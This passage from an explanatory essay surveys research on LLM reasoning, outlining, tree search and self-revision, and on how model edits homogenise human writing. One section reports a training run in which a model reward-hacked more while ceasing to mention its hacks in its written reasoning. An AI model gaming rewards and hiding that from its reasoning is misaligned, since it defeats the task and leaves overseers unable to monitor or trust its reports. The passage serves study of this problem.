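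On MMLU, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA Diamond, they started much lower and improved as the model wrote. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the reader of the text became more accurate, with a difference near zero meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions was also unnecessary or came late.

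Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. But some of the reasoning was genuine. Models backtracked or suddenly found a solution almost only in responses where their internal answer also shifted a lot.

This largely resolves the conflict. If a model can find the answer in one pass, its written reasoning may not contribute to it, and erasing that reasoning will change little unless training has made the model depend on it. If one pass isn't enough, the model has to work the answer out in the text. The counting task of Xu and colleagues is a clear example, because their probe could not detect the answer until the model had counted the last digit.

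Whether the choice is made in the written reasoning also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that larger DeepSeek models had the answer to an MMLU question earlier in their reasoning than smaller ones. GPT-6 Astra can follow a chain of ten links without writing it out, so when it does write out such a chain, the text may not contribute to its answer, even if an older model needed every line.

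The harbour story is an easy case, since comparing two lamps takes few steps. An experimenter could let a model reason about the ending and then change "the south lamp is dark" to "the south lamp is burning" in the reasoning, but not in the story. If the ending changes, the model relied on the written reasoning. If it stays the same, the model either made the choice earlier or used the original story instead.

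A model's answer fits worst when a question looks easy but has an unusual answer, because the model may give the typical answer without checking for the detail that rules it out. Most of these experiments used questions with short answers, so they don't show how often this happens with stories or advice.

### Training a model to keep quiet

Training can also change how much the written reasoning reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

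According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

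In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This suggests that the penalty on the text caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. The result doesn't show where the model made its decisions, because a shortcut may be simple enough to choose in one pass, or the model may have worked it out in writing without calling it a shortcut.

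## Writing a plan first and revising afterwards

When a model writes a story from start to finish, its early sentences can't draw on later ones, and the basic generation loop never goes back to change them. Users and developers work around this by having the model outline the story first, revise a finished draft, or write several drafts for someone to choose from. These methods give the model, or whoever picks the draft, something to compare a choice with, but the comparison can still lead to a poor choice.

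### How each method changes the harbour story

Suppose a user asks for a harbour story in which the ship turns away. The captain's orders allow this only if exactly one lamp is burning. A model that doesn't make this connection will light each lamp as often as it usually does, so exactly one will be burning in only 26% of its stories, and in the rest the captain will disobey orders for no reason.

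An outline puts the lamps and the ending within a few lines of each other, and it doesn't have to follow the order of the story. If the model writes down the ending first, it can choose the lamps to fit it, much as models solved the star graph once they wrote the path backwards from the goal. When the model reaches chapter nine, its context already includes the fact that the south lamp is dark.

A second draft can fix a story that already contains the contradiction. The model writes the new chapter one with the whole first draft in its context, so it can use the old ending in every new sentence. It still has to detect that the lamps and the ending don't match.

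Several drafts help in a different way. Suppose the earlier chapters are already written, the lamps differ, and the model has only the last chapter to write. If it uses neither lamp, it gives the right ending, Y, a probability of 26%. At least one of five independent drafts will then end with Y 78% of the time (1 − 0.74⁵). Whether the reader gets that draft depends on how the choice is made:

| How the final draft is chosen | Chance that it has the right ending |
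|---|---|
| Only one draft | 26% |
| The most common ending among five drafts | 11% |
| Any draft with the usual ending, if there is one | 0.1% |
| A draft whose ending fits the lamps, if there is one | 78% |

A vote makes matters worse here because the wrong ending is the most common one. The extra drafts help only if whoever chooses among them checks each ending against the lamps.

### From five-word plans to detailed outlines

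Outline-first writing is older than chatbots. *Plan-and-Write* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and a dataset of 98,161 five-sentence stories. It reduced each story to one important word per sentence, so a story about a bike accident became "Carrie, bike, sneak, nervous, leg". One system learned to write all five words from a title and then turn them into a story. Another alternated between planning a word and writing a sentence.

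Human judges preferred the stories written from a complete plan in 50% of comparisons and those written by alternating between planning and writing in 30%. The two systems also used somewhat different networks, so the timing of the plan may not explain the whole difference. When judges compared the complete-plan stories with those from a similar network that had no plan, the main advantage was in staying on topic (39% of judgements against 16%). The advantage in coherence was smaller (39% against 32%).

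Stories of 2,000 words or more need a longer procedure. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, built one around GPT-3:

1. From a short premise, the model writes a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline.
2. For each point, it drafts several passages. Before each passage, the program assembles a new prompt from the relevant character notes, the outline so far, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the last passage in full.
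3. Two smaller models rank alternative versions of the passage by how well they continue the story and how well they match the outline.
4. The program keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation, and asks the model to correct any passage that contradicts it.

Judges found 60% of these stories coherent and 64% relevant to the premise, compared with 46% and 44% of stories that GPT-3 wrote straight through. The plain version could use only the latest 768 tokens of its prompt, so it no longer had access to the early pages. The plan therefore helped partly by preserving earlier information, and current models need much less of that help for a story of this length.

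In this early system, removing the plan lowered coherence by about 17 points and removing the ranking of alternative versions lowered it by about 14, but removing the corrections made little difference. The program was poor at spotting contradictions, and its edits sometimes introduced unwanted changes.

The stories also left out parts of their own three-point outlines, so having a plan in the context does not ensure that the model follows it. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a more detailed outline and closer control of the writing. The program splits each outline point into smaller events, then splits those again, adding a setting and characters to each. While GPT-3 writes, a small second model raises the probability of words that fit the current event. The increase starts at zero and grows until the passage has covered the event, because a large increase throughout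 makes the text repetitive. In comparisons of passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words, DOC beat Re3 by 22.5 percentage points on coherence, 28.2 on following the outline and 20.7 on interest.

A more detailed outline moves more of the creative decisions into the planning stage, where the model can also make average choices. If it plans the harbour story's last chapter without checking the lamps, it will plan for the ship to come in and then follow that plan. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) points out that early mistakes carry over into later steps, and that a rigid outline makes them harder to fix without rewriting a lot of text.

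There is little evidence from newer models. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, tested seven methods, four of which use outlines, on the same DeepSeek model. No single method was best for single chapters, groups of chapters and whole books, and outline quality correlated only moderately with text quality. But the same model wrote and judged the work. It also drew the outlines from existing texts, so the outline scores mostly measure how well an outline matches a finished book, not whether it would help with writing a new one.

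Developers have also started to train models to plan. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write very long texts. The model is prompted to brainstorm, outline, ask itself clarifying questions and review its work before giving the final version. Such training can in principle teach a model which plans lead to good chapters, but without a test for a good chapter, the model learns to produce whatever its grader scores highly.

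### Searching through partial solutions

A model can compare drafts before finishing them. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare unfinished solutions and drop the weak ones. One test was a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, using each once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

At each stage, GPT-4 proposed several possible next equations. For each proposal, it then rated the numbers left over three times as sure, maybe or impossible. The program kept the five best partial solutions and repeated the process until the third equation. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games this way, and 45% when the program kept only the best partial solution at each stage.

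With ordinary written reasoning, GPT-4 solved 4% of games. About 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first three words, such as "4 + 9", because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. Taking the most common answer from 100 attempts raised the score only to 9%, although at least one attempt was right in 49% of games.

The search works because a partial solution to this game is fairly easy to judge. If the numbers left are 1, 2 and 3, they are too small to reach 24. An unfinished story has no similar test, so for a creative-writing task the researchers had the model write five short plans, compare them and vote for the most promising. Unlike counting the most common ending, this vote involves reading the alternatives, but it still depends on the model's judgment of quality.

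### When a model reviews its own work

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest kind of revision. A model writes a draft, lists specific faults with a remedy for each, and rewrites the draft. It repeats the last two steps up to four times, with all earlier drafts and comments in its context. In one example, a user says they are interested in table tennis, and the first reply calls it a great way to socialise. The revised reply describes the skills involved and asks whether the user has played before, which is also a way to get missing context.

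In dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies in 74.6% of comparisons. The share of programs that GPT-4 managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In school mathematics, however, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, its mathematics score rose by more than 5 points.

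Specific comments mattered more for some tasks than for others. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with general ones and zero with none. For speeding up programs, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, in the same order, so either revising helped little or most of its benefit didn't depend on how detailed the comments were.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that unaided review could make a model's answers worse. GPT-4's score on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, apparently because asking it to review its answer made it more likely to switch to another plausible option.

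Whether a review helps depends on how many mistakes it repairs and how many right answers it spoils. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The share of right answers after the review is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r.

The better the first answers are, the less room the review has for error. If 95.5% of them are right and the review repairs half of the mistakes, it gains about 2.3 points, but it loses all of that if it spoils more than 2.4% of the right answers. Some earlier studies avoided this problem by stopping the review whenever the answer was already right, which makes s zero. GPT-4 reached 97.5% this way, but a user who already knew which answers were right wouldn't need the review.

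Huang and colleagues also objected to an earlier result from Self-Refine. One of its tasks was to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, and the feedback step contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. When the researchers moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The original gain had come from giving the model instructions that the first prompt left out.

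The other objection is that revision takes more computation, since it requires several responses per question. In a test with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, copies of the model that debated their answers scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a simple majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. Voting helps here because correct responses all reach the same number, while mistakes in arithmetic often lead to different ones. It would not help in the same way with the harbour story, where the responses share the same mistakes.

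### What has changed with newer models

The verdict from 2023 no longer holds for every kind of task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested more recent models, again without outside feedback. They used logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, two sets of difficult questions (BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam) and three word games. A selection of the results shows what the reviews repaired and spoiled, as shares of all the questions:

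| Model and task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

On the logic puzzles, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, because the model can go through the conditions one at a time. On the other questions, review often spoiled about as many answers as it fixed. Models gained more on the kinds of BBEH question whose answers other models had rated as easier to check, and little or nothing on questions such as which film to recommend.

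Claude Haiku 4.5 also got worse at Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so whether it replaced a clue hardly depended on how good the clue was.

The stronger Gemini models gained less, perhaps because they already correct themselves in their written reasoning before they answer. But *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, accuracy under self-correction falls as the reasoning gets longer, even in those trained to reason. Stav and colleagues didn't test long writing or programming, where reviews are most common. They also didn't compare review with a vote among the same number of separate answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection about compute still applies.

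### Why tests help where taste does not

A model's comments on its own draft come from the same context and weights as the draft, so they can't add information about the right answer. They can make existing information easier to use, for example by stating that the two lamps differ. A test result does add information, because it depends on what happened when the program ran. Compilers and proof checkers also add information, because they check each step against fixed rules, however familiar the step looks.

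This is also why sampling pays off so well in programming, where a good set of tests can pick out the attempt that works.

But a test depends on its author's assumptions. In the shop that stores prices in pence, a £20 order is stored as 2000, and a £5 discount should leave 1500. A test with these numbers catches the faulty line `price - 5`, which leaves 1995. If the model writes the test itself and still assumes that prices are in pounds, the test will check that 20 becomes 15, and the faulty line will pass. A compiler would accept the line too. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one somebody needed.

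A model can make similar checks on parts of a story. If told to, it can verify that the ending agrees with the lamps and the captain's orders. But it has no rule for deciding whether the ending is moving or a paragraph is too plain, so it falls back on general preferences about good writing. If those preferences share the human raters' bias towards the familiar, each round of revision may remove what was unusual about the draft. The high scores for revised dialogue don't rule this out, because they measure only whether judges preferred the new replies.

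### Revision that makes texts more alike

Model edits of human writing show this effect more directly. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions ranging from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

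They then compared embeddings of the essays before and after revision. The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in many directions, while the models' were larger and moved them in a common direction, into an area with no human essays. Instructing the models to change as little as possible, or only the grammar, reduced the shift but did not remove it. Even with minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives.

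An embedding reflects style as well as meaning, so a common shift doesn't prove that the models changed what the essays argued, but individual examples show that they did. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so America may not be ready for them. A grammar edit by Claude Haiku reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, yet the essay still concluded that America was not ready.

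Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and measured how much the complexity of the writing varied between texts. The variance fell by 21% to 50% in the cases where the drop was statistically significant. Llama's grammar edits instead made the abstracts slightly more varied, though that could be chance.

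As a simple model, suppose rewriting keeps a fraction k of each text's distance from the average complexity, so the variance falls to k² of its original value. The 21% to 50% drop in variance then gives a k between 0.89 and 0.71, which means each text would move 11% to 29% of the way towards the average. If two more rounds had the same effect, 13% to 49% of the original variance would remain. The study covered only one rewrite of each text, so it doesn't show whether later rounds have as large an effect.

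Moving towards the average can improve a needlessly tangled sentence, but it does harm when the writer had a reason for the unusual choice, which a model polishing the text may not know. Rewriting also removed some signs of who the author was. Programs that guess traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from a text became about 6 percentage points less accurate on average.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether rewriting preserves meaning. Sourati and colleagues conclude that it does, because 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. But the score for a whole text can stay high even when an edit reverses the meaning of one sentence, and that sentence may be the conclusion. The studies also used different models, texts and instructions, so both results could be right for the texts they cover.

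One way to reduce the damage is to use a model's edits as examples of what to avoid. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* describes asking a model to improve a passage, which turns it into typical chatbot prose, and then presenting the edited version as the draft and the original as the improvement. For one very short story, the model's suggestions improved when the writer had it explain why its earlier ones were bad. This is a practitioner's observation, not a controlled test.

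Another way is to ask the model for advice and have a person do the rewriting. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who had the model write much of the text took a neutral position 69% more often than people without access. They felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The 28 people who generated little or no text with the model wrote essays much like those of people without access. But participants chose how much to rely on the model, so those who wrote their own essays may have had firmer opinions from the start.
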